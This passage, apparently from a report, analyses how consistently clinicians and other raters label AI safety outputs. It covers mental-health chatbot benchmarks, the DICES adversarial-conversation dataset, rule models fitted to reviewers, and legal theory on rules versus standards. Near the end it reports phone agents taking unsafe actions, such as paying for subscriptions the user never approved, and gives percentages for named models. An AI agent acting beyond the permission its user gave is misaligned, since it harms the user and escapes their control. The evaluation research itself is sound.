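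The split votes are a better clue to the remaining disagreement. In 113 cases two clinicians outvoted the third, but the psychologist was outvoted in only seven. If all three had been equally likely to dissent, the number would have been about 38. If psychologists and counsellors had different professional outlooks, the psychologist should often have been outvoted. The pattern looks more like occasional slips and misreadings by individual counsellors and therapists, although the psychologists may also have known the rubric better.

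### How one item can reverse a rating

The most common kind of disagreement in this study was also the most extreme, although most disagreements on an ordered scale are usually between nearby ratings. In 27.5 percent of the 229 disagreements, one clinician chose "Best Practice" and another chose "High Potential for Harm". The second most common kind, at 22.3 percent, was between "Best Practice" and "Suboptimal".

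The scoring rule explains much of this. On each dimension, the most severe item a clinician ticks sets the rating, and good behaviour elsewhere cannot offset it. A chatbot earns "Best Practice" only if the clinician finds no fault.

Suppose a chatbot listens well, encourages the user to confide in a friend, and suggests calling "your local crisis line" without naming one. Clinicians tick one item if the chatbot failed to give a specific crisis service that is open around the clock. Two clinicians may agree on everything else about the conversation but disagree about whether this suggestion is specific enough. The one who finds it too vague ticks the item, and the dimension becomes "High Potential for Harm". The other ticks nothing and records "Best Practice".

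So an extreme split in the ratings doesn't necessarily mean an extreme difference in clinical judgement. The rule is defensible, because a warm conversation doesn't make up for leaving out an emergency contact, but it makes the results fragile. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that a single item can produce opposite ratings and that this may weaken the rubric's validity. They are considering a version in which raters answer every harm item instead of skipping ahead after the first failure. That would let a team see whether two clinicians differ on one item or ten.

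The clinicians chose the most serious label, "High Potential for Harm," for 23.9 percent of ratings. The published figures imply that when one clinician chose it, a second did too between 72 and 90 percent of the time, depending on which labels the unspecified disagreements involved. Even 72 percent is far higher than the 33 percent that the same kind of calculation gave in the rare-failure example.

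### Three psychiatrists and eight scales

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) obtained a very different result in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. The Stanford-led team wrote prompts in the voice of people with conditions ranging from depression and psychosis to ADHD, and varied how severe the symptoms were and how openly the person described them. Four language models produced 360 replies.

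Three psychiatrists, chosen for their different specialties and outlooks, attended a 90-minute calibration session. They reviewed the rating scales, discussed what each point meant, practised on examples and talked through their differences. Each then rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors: severity of potential harm, likelihood of harm, correctness, relevance, active listening, empathy, boundaries and practical encouragement.

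The ICC for a single psychiatrist's score ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening. Averaging all three psychiatrists' scores raised these figures, but only to between 0.223 and 0.556. Any two psychiatrists gave exactly the same score about a third of the time.

Alpha for boundaries was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues take to mean that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others scored it low. But a constant difference in strictness could also make alpha negative. If one reviewer gives every reply a 4 and another gives every reply a 2, alpha is close to −1, even though they haven't disagreed about which replies are better. The ICC for boundaries was low but positive, so apart from differences in strictness, the psychiatrists' scores tended slightly to rise and fall together.

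On boundaries, Rater A averaged 3.82, Rater B 3.54 and Rater C 2.13. A rough calculation from these averages and the ICC suggests that constant differences in strictness account for about two-thirds of the variance in the boundaries scores. Without those differences, the ICC would be around 0.3, which is still poor.

### Disagreement about the gravest risks

Jafari and colleagues report that the psychiatrists disagreed most where mistakes could be most dangerous. The mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance of the three scores from their mean, was 0.598 for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. Seven of the ten most disputed replies concerned suicide or self-harm.

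The pattern is real but smaller than the paper's summary suggests. The average deviations for suicide and ADHD both lie between the deviations for two ordinary sets of scores, 4, 4 and 5 (0.44) and 3, 4 and 5 (0.67). The 95 percent interval for the gap between the two averages runs from 0.024 to 0.256. Replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations had a deviation of 0.602, slightly higher than that of the suicide replies, although suicide and self-harm rank above every other category in the abstract.

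VERA-MH deals only with suicide risk, and its clinicians still reached agreement of 0.77. The topic may make agreement harder, but it evidently doesn't prevent it.

### What the psychiatrists said in interviews

After the ratings, the team interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes and found three coherent outlooks. Expert A looked first for potential harm and accepted replies that avoided it even if they did little else. Expert B worried about replies so cold or generic that the user would close the chat and never try again. Expert C stressed culture and circumstances, and wanted chatbots to admit how little they know about the user.

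These accounts fit some of the scores well. Expert C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for boundaries, explaining that a chatbot could earn a high score only by explicitly reminding the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Few did. Of the 170 replies that Expert A rated 4, Expert C rated 163 a 2. Careless labelling would not produce such a regular pattern.

The experts' philosophies may be coherent, but they explain the harm scores less well. The paper describes Expert C as finding the replies more harmful and less helpful than the others did, and cites C's high averages for severity (4.73) and likelihood (4.78). But on the rubric shown to the psychiatrists, a 5 means no foreseeable harm. On that scale, Expert C saw the least danger of the three, despite being the strictest on empathy and boundaries. Expert B, who was concerned with engagement, saw the most danger.

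The scales also caused trouble. Scores for severity and likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.914, so the psychiatrists barely separated the two. Empathy and boundaries had a correlation of 0.901 for Expert B, who seems to have made a single judgement and entered it under both headings, but only 0.051 for Expert C, who treated them as unrelated.

### Must a chatbot state that it is an AI?

Expert A thought a reply handled boundaries well if it did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Expert C wanted an explicit reminder. Jafari and colleagues call this a value disagreement about the proper role of AI, and both positions are reasonable.

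The wording of the scale left room for the disagreement, though. A score of 2 means "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and a 4 means a clear statement of the chatbot's role plus a recommendation of professional care when warranted. Many replies would contain no disclaimer, avoid diagnosis and suggest seeing a doctor, and no point on the scale describes that combination. Expert C's 2 fits the missing disclaimer, while Expert A's 4 fits the suggestion to see a doctor. The missed-dose reviewers had the same kind of problem, where a single sentence contained both a value disagreement and a policy ambiguity.

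VERA-MH's rubric settles the matter by rating a chatbot "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm" on that dimension if it fails to disclose its AI status or to remind the user of it, unless it has done something worse. Expert C's reminder is therefore required for "Best Practice", but leaving it out doesn't count as dangerous, which is closer to Expert A's view. Both experts could apply the rule and give the same reply the same label without changing their minds about good care.

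This is a policy decision, and reviewers' agreement when applying it doesn't show that it is correct. A chatbot that interrupts a distressed user with repeated reminders might drive the user away, as Expert B feared.

### Other differences between the studies

| | VERA-MH pilot | VERA-MH main study | Stanford-led study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 15 | 6, with 3 per conversation | 3, who rated everything |
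| Material | 75 conversations | 90 conversations | 360 single replies |
| Method of rating | Five broad options | 30 specific items leading to four labels | Eight five-point scales |
| Preparation | Limited training | Training and calibration, with checks after each batch | One 90-minute session |
| Choice of clinicians | Licensed clinicians | Team leads at one company | Chosen for diverse outlooks |
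| Exact matches between pairs | 43% | 83% | About 34% |
| Alpha, all questions together | Not reported | 0.77 | 0.147 |

Pooling ratings across dimensions can inflate agreement, so an alpha of 0.77 pooled over five dimensions should not be compared directly with ICCs for single factors. Suppose two reviewers ignore the conversations and each fail 80 percent of them at random on one dimension and 20 percent on another. Alpha is about zero on each dimension but 0.36 for the two together, because both reviewers fail more conversations on the first dimension than on the second.

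The same effect appears in the psychiatrists' data, where the eight alphas average 0.03 and the pooled figure is 0.147. Bentley and colleagues also checked whether conversations with no sign of risk inflated agreement, since these automatically get "Not Relevant" on the later dimensions and so yield several agreements from one judgement. Removing those ratings made little difference. The gap between the two pooled figures, 0.77 and 0.147, is too wide for the choice of statistic to explain.

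The spread of quality among the replies also affects the ICC. The VERA-MH clinicians used every label often, from "Suboptimal" (34 percent) to "Not Relevant" (12 percent), while the psychiatrists' harm scores were mostly near the safe end of the scale. When replies are all of similar quality, even small differences between reviewers give a low ICC. If reviewers and error contribute a variance of 0.3 and the replies contribute 0.1, the ICC is 0.25. Adding some plainly terrible replies might raise the replies' variance to 0.9 and the ICC to 0.75, without any change in how the reviewers score. This helps to explain the psychiatrists' low ICCs, but not why pairs of them gave identical scores only a third of the time.

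The VERA-MH clinicians also had more context. They read conversations of up to 20 turns, in which a user might deny a plan or mention one late, while the psychiatrists saw one message and one reply. Expert B said they had to imagine the recipient, and that another rater might imagine someone else. Some of the psychiatrists' disagreement may therefore come from missing context, which a clearer rubric or more practice would not supply.

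The choice of clinicians pushed agreement in opposite directions in the two studies. Spring Health employed all six VERA-MH raters, so they may have learned the same procedures and the same attitude to risk before they saw the rubric. Bentley and colleagues concede that this could have inflated agreement. The Stanford-led team deliberately looked for a varied group, so neither panel shows how closely a typical group of clinicians would agree.

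The two teams also had different interests. Spring Health paid for the VERA-MH study, and everyone who wrote it works for the company and holds equity in it. When Spring Health released the benchmark, its chief medical officer, who co-wrote the study, said the company wanted "an AI tool standard" for safety. A benchmark on which clinicians disagreed would make a poor standard. In the company's favour, it has published the conversations, the clinicians' ratings and the successive versions of the rubric, so others can recalculate the result. The Stanford-led team had no benchmark to promote, but a striking result also benefits a paper about the limits of human feedback. That team has released its ratings too.

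### Would more calibration have helped the psychiatrists?

Jafari and colleagues conclude, for three reasons, that better calibration could not have removed the disagreement. First, the psychiatrists had already had a calibration session, and a longer one might have produced conformity instead of independent judgement. Second, the researchers used interviews to trace the disagreement to differences in clinical philosophy, not to confusion. Third, as Expert B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response," and discussion can't uncover a correct answer where none exists.

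The study doesn't test the first claim, because everybody had the same 90 minutes, or about 11 minutes per scale including the practice ratings. Unlike Spring Health's team, this team did not stop after 30 replies to check agreement. A check then would almost certainly have shown that Expert C was giving nearly every reply a 2 for boundaries, and the team could have decided whether the scale required an explicit disclaimer. The paper acknowledges in its list of limitations that further calibration might address some of the differences.

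The interviews are good evidence that Expert C applied a stable rule. They are weaker evidence about the rest, because the psychiatrists explained their scores only after finishing and may have been rationalizing them. Nobody rated the same reply twice, so the study can't separate a psychiatrist's lasting outlook from ordinary inconsistency. There was also only one psychiatrist per outlook, so the differences could reflect the three individuals rather than their philosophies.

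Jafari and colleagues also write that adjudication would require an expert to abandon a clinical philosophy. It wouldn't under Röttger and colleagues' prescriptive approach, because Expert A could record that a reply lacks a disclaimer and still believe the disclaimer is unnecessary.

More calibration might have produced matching labels, but it could not have shown that the psychiatrists agreed about good care. For teams that want to know what experts believe, Jafari and colleagues suggest asking the experts to state their clinical framework before they begin, keeping the ratings separate by framework, and sending the most disputed replies for closer human oversight. They also recommend calculating agreement for each dimension before deciding how to combine scores, which is sound advice for either kind of project.

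### What OpenAI's percentages leave out

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) also reports how often clinicians agreed. Psychiatrists and psychologists judged more than 1,800 replies to users with signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal thoughts or an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable or undesirable 71 to 77 percent of the time, which OpenAI calls "fair inter-rater reliability".

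OpenAI does not report how often the clinicians used each label, so readers can't correct the 71 to 77 percent agreement for chance. If clinicians called half the replies undesirable, kappa would be 0.42 to 0.54, which is modest. If they called one in five undesirable, it would be 0.09 to 0.28, which is close to useless for judging individual replies.

The range also does not show whether clinicians disagreed more about suicide than about emotional attachment, or whether a few clinicians caused most of the disagreements. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, doesn't show this either, because it reports scores from model graders but not how often clinicians agreed.

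Agreement among the VERA-MH clinicians was high compared with these figures. If their four labels are reduced to "High Potential for Harm" and everything else, between 87 and 95 percent of pairs of ratings matched. The comparison is loose because "undesirable" covers much milder faults than "high potential for harm", and because OpenAI chose difficult conversations on which its models were likely to fail.

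Low agreement doesn't necessarily undermine OpenAI's main finding that GPT-5 gave 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o. Random labelling mistakes would tend to make an improvement look smaller. If each clinician labelled 13 percent of undesirable replies as acceptable and 13 percent of acceptable replies as undesirable, a true fall in undesirable replies from 40 to 20 percent would look like a fall from 42.6 to 27.8 percent. But mistakes that favoured GPT-5's style could exaggerate the improvement.

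### Later versions of VERA-MH

VERA-MH has changed since the clinicians rated it. In *VERA-MH*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) describe a version with 100 simulated users instead of ten. A flow chart of up to 35 questions replaces the 30-item form. Most questions have yes-or-no answers, the most serious come first within each dimension, and each answer determines the next question. The new version keeps the rule about disclosing AI status.

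The paper cites the study by Bentley and colleagues for its claim that this structure made clinicians more consistent with each other. That study had no second panel using a different format, so it can't isolate the effect of the structure. The claim is plausible because the clinicians did much better with specific items than with the pilot's broad options, but they had also had more training and regular feedback.

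The 0.77 may not carry over to the new version either. With more questions, there are more places where one answer can change a rating, and 100 simulated users will raise cases that ten did not. Bentley and colleagues call for validating the rubric again after each update. They also want to test it with clinicians from outside the company and on conversations with real users. The simulated users in their study were only moderately convincing, averaging 2.89 out of 5 for realistic communication. Clinicians' ratings of how openly these users disclosed their suicidal thoughts matched the intended level only 36.5 percent of the time.

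An outside panel would be most informative if its members already disagreed about care. Psychiatrists as different as Experts A, B and C could train on the VERA-MH form and rate the published conversations, then record separately whether they approved of each chatbot's conduct. If their labels matched but their opinions differed, the form's specific items would explain much of the 0.77 agreement. If their labels still diverged, the habits that six colleagues at Spring Health already shared would explain more of it.

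## Patterns of disagreement in labelled safety data

Panels of three or six clinicians are too small to show whether a disagreement comes from one person's habits or from a view that many people hold. A few safety datasets have labels from dozens of reviewers per item, or more than a hundred, and researchers can search these for patterns. But because the labels already exist, researchers can't test how a different guideline would change them.

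### The DICES-350 conversations

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Reviewers in the US judged the chatbot's last reply in each conversation against 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations such as endorsing a brand. A "yes" to any question made the overall label unsafe. Under this rule, a reviewer who wrongly answered "yes" to one question in a hundred would label about 15 percent of safe replies unsafe, if the mistakes were independent.

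Papers give different sizes for this dataset because they count different things. Aroyo and colleagues had 123 reviewers each rate all 350 conversations, then removed 19 reviewers for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. *GRASP* (2023), a framework for measuring whether groups of people hold distinct views, uses the remaining 104 and counts each reviewer's answers to all 16 questions about each conversation, which makes 104 × 350 × 16 = 582,400 annotations. Oesterling and colleagues use all 123 and count one overall label per reviewer for each conversation, which makes 123 × 350 = 43,050.

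The filter changed the make-up of the panel as well as the total, because 14 of the 19 removed reviewers were men. About 15 percent of the reviewers whose habits Oesterling and colleagues study did work that the dataset's makers considered unreliable.

Each reviewer reported their gender, age group and race or ethnicity. Which racial or ethnic group agreed most depends on the measure. Latine reviewers had significantly higher inter-rater reliability than other groups. White reviewers had the largest share choosing the most popular answer, and multiracial reviewers had the smallest. The two results are compatible if the reliability measure corrects for chance, because a group that labels most replies safe can have large majorities and still have low reliability.

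*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) found low agreement across demographic groups in another safety dataset, but not among expert raters. Low agreement across groups does not by itself show that the groups have different views, because the members of each group may disagree just as much among themselves. A group has a distinct view only if its members agree with each other more than with outsiders, so the paper reports both levels of agreement.

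The largest disagreement in DICES-350 is between the reviewers and the experts. A trust and safety specialist gave each conversation a gold label, and a pool of five others verified it. The reviewers' majority vote differed from the gold label on 34 percent of conversations. In 30 percent, the expert found the reply unsafe and the majority did not, and in 4 percent the reverse was true. If half the conversations had an unsafe gold label, which is roughly what the sampling aimed for, the majority identified 40 percent of them, and kappa between the majority and the gold labels was 0.32.

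These experts also write guidelines for reviewers, so the gold labels are close to what this report has called the owners' reading. It is less clear whether the other reviewers were meant to apply that reading. Aroyo and colleagues gave them detailed criteria, as in Röttger and colleagues' prescriptive approach, but present the reviewers' answers as opinions from a diverse public. A reviewer who differs from the gold label therefore hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

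### Fitting a rule model to each reviewer

Oesterling and colleagues try to find out why the labels differ. Their method, the Annotator Policy Model, uses only the labels themselves, because people's explanations of their labels are often unreliable and take time to collect.

The method begins with a list of concepts that might matter to safety, such as a mention of a weapon. For DICES, the list also describes what each party did, with entries such as "user: asks for advice" and "model: asks a follow-up question". A language model then marks each concept as present or absent in each conversation. Oesterling and colleagues tried two kinds of simple model to predict one reviewer's labels from these marks. One adds up the weights of the concepts present and predicts "unsafe" when the total is high enough. The other, which they used for individual DICES reviewers, is a list of rules. Each rule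 is a combination of concepts, and the model predicts "unsafe" if any rule matches. Both kinds predict "safe" unless some concept counts against the reply.

Finally, they fit the same kind of model to the gold labels and look for rules that are in the reviewer's list but not the gold list. For the missed-dose replies, Carol's list might contain "model: approves a larger dose". Ana's might contain "user: plans to take a larger dose", which would show that she was labelling the user's plan even if she never said so.

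Oesterling and colleagues tested the method on five language models acting as judges. The fitted models predicted the judges' labels with 71 to 83 percent accuracy on one dataset and 74 to 80 percent on another. The abstract's figure of over 80 percent holds for only three of the five judges, on one of the two datasets. The rule lists identified only 47 to 78 percent of the responses a judge had called unsafe on the first dataset, and 48 to 62 percent on the second.

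Two further tests are more encouraging. When the researchers told one copy of a language model to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, the fitted models recovered the difference. They also had a language model edit unsafe responses to remove whatever the fitted model had flagged. The judge and its fitted model gave the same label to most of the edited responses, although some edits only added a disclaimer.

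None of these tests used individual human reviewers, who may be less consistent than a language model. The paper's main text gives no accuracy for the models of individual DICES reviewers. Any such figure would need to be compared with a baseline, because just over 60 percent of the labels from the 104 retained reviewers were "safe", so a model that always predicted "safe" would be right that often on average.

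The concepts are also a weak point. Oesterling and colleagues wanted them to be plain facts about the text, so that differences between fitted models would reflect differences between reviewers. "Model: changing the subject" is close to a plain fact, but "Model: kind and empathetic" is itself a judgement, made by a fairly small language model.

### Three patterns in the reviewers' rules

Comparing the reviewers' labels with the gold labels showed three patterns of disagreement. Some reviewers labelled conversations unsafe when the user said something harmful but the chatbot responded safely. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The third pattern was treating follow-up questions about a harmful topic as harmful because they invite the user to continue. The gold label is "safe" in the examples Oesterling and colleagues give for each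 pattern.

They classify the first pattern as an operational failure (an execution error, in this report's terms) and the other two as policy ambiguity. A clearer guideline could settle those two. Its owners would have to decide, for instance, whether changing the subject is enough when a user makes a racist remark, or whether a follow-up question is acceptable only if it checks on the user's safety.

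The first pattern may be due more to the wording of the questions than its classification suggests. The screen highlighted the chatbot's last reply, which gave reviewers a cue about what to judge. But Aroyo and colleagues describe several of the questions as asking whether "the conversation" contains harmful content, bias or misinformation. If reviewers saw that phrase, those who counted the user's messages were reading the question literally, and changing the phrase would help more than retraining them.

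The first two patterns are also hard to tell apart because chatbots tend to change the subject when a user says something offensive. Someone who was reacting to the user could end up with a rule about deflection because it fitted their 350 labels slightly better. Researchers could separate the explanations by showing people the same evasive reply after an offensive message and after a harmless one. Oesterling and colleagues tested edited texts only on language models.

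All three patterns explain why a reviewer labelled something unsafe when the expert did not. In majority votes, however, the opposite disagreement was much more common. The expert found harm in about 105 conversations that the majority passed, while the majority found harm in only about 14 that the expert passed. To explain those 105, the researchers would have to look for rules in the gold list that are missing from the reviewers' lists. A team that clarified the rules on deflection and follow-up questions might settle many individual disputes and still leave most of the gap between the majority and the experts.

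Oesterling and colleagues also fitted models to the majority vote within each demographic group. The rules for Millennials included one that was absent for Gen X and older reviewers. It matched a conversation with a user who believed in a flat Earth, in which the chatbot replied warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials considered this reply unsafe, while the older group was more likely to accept it. Reviewers with a college degree objected to a reply about tea for a cough that could pass for medical advice, but those with a high school education or less did not.

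To check that such rules reflect real differences, the researchers looked at conversations that one group called unsafe and another called safe. They counted how many matched a rule unique to the first group but no rule that the groups shared. Unique rules often matched these conversations. But the researchers appear to have tested the rules on the same conversations that produced them, which makes a match more likely. Fitting the rules on half the conversations and testing them on the rest would be a stronger test.

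Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows what reviewers disagree about but not why. The college graduates may value caution more, know more about coughs, or have interpreted "misinformation" differently, and the fitted rule would look the same in each case.

### Agreement by type of question

Reviewers agree more on some questions than on others, even when the same reviewers judge the same responses. *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) provides an unusually large comparison, in which three language models labelled 32,000 outputs on several questions. Agreement among models is only indirect evidence about agreement among people. People also labelled a separate sample of 400 records, chosen to include many borderline cases, and the researchers compared the labels these people agreed on with the final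 labels from the automated process.

| Question | Possible answers | Kappa between pairs of model annotators | Kappa between final labels and human consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the response refuse, or redirect the user safely? | Yes or no | 0.74–0.82 | 0.57 |
| Did it help the user towards the harmful goal, even partly? | Yes or no | 0.49–0.61 | 0.53 |
| How safe was the response overall? | 0 to 4 | 0.16–0.50 | 0.27 |
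| How well did the model's summary of the request match a reference summary? | 0 to 4 | 0.08–0.25 | 0.47 |
| Was that match good enough to pass (3 or higher)? | Yes or no | 0.25–0.48 | 0.74 |

The model annotators agreed most on refusal, which is usually visible in the response's wording. Partial help is harder to label because annotators have to decide how much general information counts as assistance. Agreement was lowest on the fourth question, for which the annotators had a written reference for the request's action, object, goal, context and format, and scored how much of it another model had recovered. This is easy to mistake for a question about what the user intended, but low agreement on it doesn't show that reviewers can't judge a user's intentions.

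The scale probably accounts for part of the difference, since unweighted kappa counts scores one point apart as full disagreement. When Wang and colleagues reduced the five scores to pass or fail, agreement rose for every pair of annotators. The comparison with people also ranks the questions differently, with the pass-or-fail question first and refusal second. So the table supports using fewer scale points, but not a general ranking of questions from easy to hard.

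The published agreement and kappa figures for all three pairs of annotators together imply how often each annotator said "yes". One annotator's rate differed from the other two by roughly 25 and 19 percentage points, and well over nine in ten of its disagreements with each of them ran in the same direction. The other two disagreed with each other in both directions. An annotator whose disagreements nearly all run one way has probably set a different threshold for when partial help counts as "help". Paired examples on either side of that threshold would be a sensible remedy, whereas disagreements in both directions would call for reading the cases one at a time.

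The annotators agreed perfectly, with a kappa of 1, on a separate question: whether the model had wrongly refused a legitimate request. The final labels include only one such refusal in 2,000 responses to benign requests, so the perfect score seems to rest on that one case and gives almost no indication of how the annotators would label a set with many wrongful refusals.

### What image reviewers wrote in their comments

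Reviewers' comments can suggest reasons for their judgements that labels leave out. *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025), a separate study by Google researchers, analysed 5,372 optional comments from people who had judged 1,000 AI-generated images. The 637 participants saw each image with the prompt that produced it, rated how harmful it was, and chose reasons such as violence, sexual content or stereotyping.

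The comments show a mistake much like Ana's. Participants had instructions to prioritize the image, but many also judged the prompt. One wrote that the image wasn't harmful "but the prompt definitely is". That participant distinguished the image from the prompt, but others may not have.

Participants also mixed judgments of harm with judgments of image quality, which the instructions did not mention. Some called a distorted face disturbing or took it as a sign of pain, while others dismissed it as a technical flaw. Guideline writers could specify how to treat distortions or add a separate question about quality. The researchers doubt that people can fully separate the two, and a badly drawn wound may upset someone as much as a realistic one.

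Some comments suggested that participants ranked harms by how obvious they were. When an image contained both nudity and stereotyping, they tended to cite the nudity rather than the stereotyping. If the form allows only one main reason, two people who noticed both problems can still give different answers. The researchers suggest asking for a primary and a secondary concern.

These comments are more useful for finding reasons than for measuring how common each reason is. A third of the participants wrote no comments. The 90 who each commented on more than 20 images must have written at least 35 percent of all comments, so a few frequent commenters could make a reason look common.

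According to the abstract, guidelines influence which images people flag and the moral reasons they give. This is plausible, and Röttger and colleagues' experiment supports the claim about flagging for social media posts. But everyone in the image study worked from the same instructions, so the study can't show what difference the instructions made.

The study did vary one piece of wording, because it asked everybody two questions: how harmful they found the image themselves, and how harmful others would find it. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average answers were:

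| Group | Harm to self | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Black participants | 1.09 | 1.23 |
| White participants | 0.70 | 1.04 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 |

Black participants averaged 0.39 points more than White participants on the first question but only 0.19 more on the second. The gap between women and men also fell by more than half. If a rubric has only a general question about how harmful an image is, each person has to choose which of these two questions to answer. Some of the apparent difference between groups could therefore come from people interpreting the question differently.

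The remaining differences have no obvious explanation. The researchers suspected that women reacted more strongly to images that sexualized women, but when they removed the 350 sexual and gender-related images, the women's pattern of answers barely changed. The more sensitive group also wasn't always the one to object. For one image whose prompt contained a racial slur against Black people, every Black participant labelled it safe and everyone else labelled it unsafe.

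### Demographic and cultural differences

Even reliable differences between groups may account for little of the disagreement between individuals. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) measured that share in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*. They searched more than a thousand records and found only eight datasets that recorded both reviewers' demographics and some indication of where the reviewers came from. One of these, DICES-990, is a companion to DICES-350 and has reviewers in India and the US. Another has about the same numbers of people and images as the image study and is probably the same dataset, so the two papers probably aren't fully independent evidence.

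For ratings on a numerical scale, their starting model was:

rating = overall average + reviewer effect + item effect + error

Saakyan and colleagues started with a model that included a reviewer effect, which is how much stricter or more lenient someone is than average. They then added age, gender and, where available, ethnicity, which explained an average of 5.3 percent of the variation between reviewers across the eight datasets. When they instead added cultural zone, a grouping of countries by their answers to the World Values Survey, it explained 5.1 percent. Both the demographic and cultural zone effects were statistically significant in six of the eight datasets.

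One dataset, in which culture explained 18.4 percent, substantially raises the average for culture. Reviewers from each culture rated different images in that dataset, so differences between the reviewers are hard to separate from differences between the images. Without that dataset, the average for culture is 3.2 percent. In DICES-990, demographics and culture each explained between 7 and 8 percent.

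Reviewers' demographics are therefore a poor predictor of how strict each will be. Two people of the same age, gender and background usually differ in strictness far more than the averages of different groups do. But these percentages measure only overall strictness, and two equally strict groups could still object to completely different items.

Saakyan and colleagues looked for culturally sensitive items by dividing countries into four groups, based on whether their values were more traditional or secular and whether they emphasized survival or self-expression. An item counted as culturally sensitive if one group probably considered it unsafe and the others probably did not. For example, all five reviewers from traditional, self-expressive countries objected to an angry remark about the Catholic Church, but none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did. Around 10 percent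 of items in most datasets met this definition, including 13 percent in DICES-990.

I'd treat 10 percent as a rough upper figure. The method accepts groups with as few as three ratings, and at that size two objections in one group and none in another are enough for an item to qualify. If every reviewer, whatever their culture, had a 30 percent chance of objecting to an item, about 17 percent of such items would qualify by chance with two groups of three. This problem affects DICES-990 much less because each conversation has around 50 ratings. With a stricter threshold, the overall share falls to about 3 percent. Even 3 percent would matter to a developer whose reviewers all came from one country. Their majority vote would pass content that most people elsewhere consider unsafe, and the developer would see no sign of this because the reviewers would mostly agree with each other.

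### Can the labels separate wording from people?

None of these studies estimates how much of the disagreement comes from wording. If demographics explain 5 percent of the variation between reviewers, the other 95 percent includes personal values, experience, carelessness and ordinary differences in strictness, as well as unclear wording. That 95 percent is also not a share of all disagreement, because variation between reviewers leaves out everything in the error term.

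Statistical models of existing labels can't easily isolate disagreement caused by a guideline's wording. If a reviewer always reads "harmful" leniently, the model counts this as a trait of the reviewer, even though one more sentence in the guideline would change the labels. If the reviewer reads it leniently on some days and strictly on others, the model counts the variation as random error. Oesterling and colleagues' rule lists have a similar limitation. They can show that two reviewers treat follow-up questions differently, but not whether a definition would make them agree.

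The closest estimate of how much disagreement comes from guideline wording is from Röttger and colleagues' experiment with contentious posts, where disagreement was about three-quarters lower with the detailed guideline than with the one-sentence definition. Some of that reduction must have come from annotators who would have labelled according to their own values if the guideline had let them. Their disagreement counts as an effect of wording in the experiment because a written rule changed their labels, but in a survey of their opinions it would still count as a difference between people.

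## Fixed rules and reviewer judgement in ambiguous cases

Even when a detailed guideline would remove most disagreement, its owners may have reasons to leave some decisions to reviewers. Legal theorists have long argued over a similar choice. A legislature can ban driving above 55 miles an hour, or it can ban driving at an excessive speed and let judges decide what is excessive. Lawyers call the speed limit a rule and the vaguer ban a standard.

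*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. The writer of a rule decides it before anyone acts, while the person judging a case decides the content of a standard afterwards. The first version of the missed-dose guideline, which banned "harmful medical advice", was a standard, so Ben and Carol had to decide for themselves what counted as harmful medical advice. The third version is a rule because it sets a threshold of one usual dose.

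### When each costs less

Rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so a rule is worth writing when the same question will come up often. Suppose the third version took 40 hours longer to write than the first and saves a reviewer two minutes on each reply it covers. The reviewers would recover those 40 hours after 1,200 labels. In the invented test of 1,000 replies, only 30 raise the question, so three reviewers produce 90 relevant labels per run and recover the time during the fourteenth run. A team that tests one chatbot once can leave the question to its reviewers, unless inconsistent labels would be a bigger problem than the time they spend. A developer that repeats the test on every new version should write the rule.

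The other drawback of a rule is that it gets some cases wrong. Frederick Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991), a philosophical study of rule-following, explains why such errors are unavoidable. A restaurant that bans dogs to keep diners from being disturbed turns away a sleeping dog (over-inclusion) and admits a screaming child (under-inclusion). A manager who waived the ban whenever it didn't serve its purpose would no longer be following a rule. The third version of the missed-dose guideline likewise fails some harmless replies and passes some dangerous ones.

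Such errors can come from a rule's lack of detail rather than from deciding in advance. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) separates when someone supplies the detail from how much they supply. The guideline's owners could make the rule fit better by listing the medicines for which a double dose is harmless. A standard can be crude in practice if a tired reviewer fails every reply that mentions tablets. A fair comparison therefore sets a detailed rule against careful judgement, or a simple rule against hasty judgement. Adding detail also makes more work for reviewers, who must learn it and look it up.

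### The case for settling answers in advance

Under a fixed rule, two chatbots that give the same reply should get the same label whoever reviews them, and a new team should be able to repeat the result later. An outsider can also check a label against the text. These advantages matter most when comparing models, as a study of AI agents that operate phones shows.

*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 700 moments from real phone use at which an agent's next action could do harm, such as paying for a subscription the user never approved. The agent's action counts as safe, unsafe or a failure to do anything useful. The label depends on the protocol, the rule for what an agent may do without asking the user again. A strict protocol favours asking whenever permission might be in doubt, while a minimal one lets the agent go ahead if the original instruction gave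 enough permission.

On about 200 cases, the researchers stored what five agents did under the strict protocol and then scored the same actions by both rules.

| Agent | Unsafe by strict labels | Unsafe by minimal labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.5% | 34.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.5% | 32.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.0% | 31.7% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 14.5% | 42.5% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 25.5% | 37.5% |

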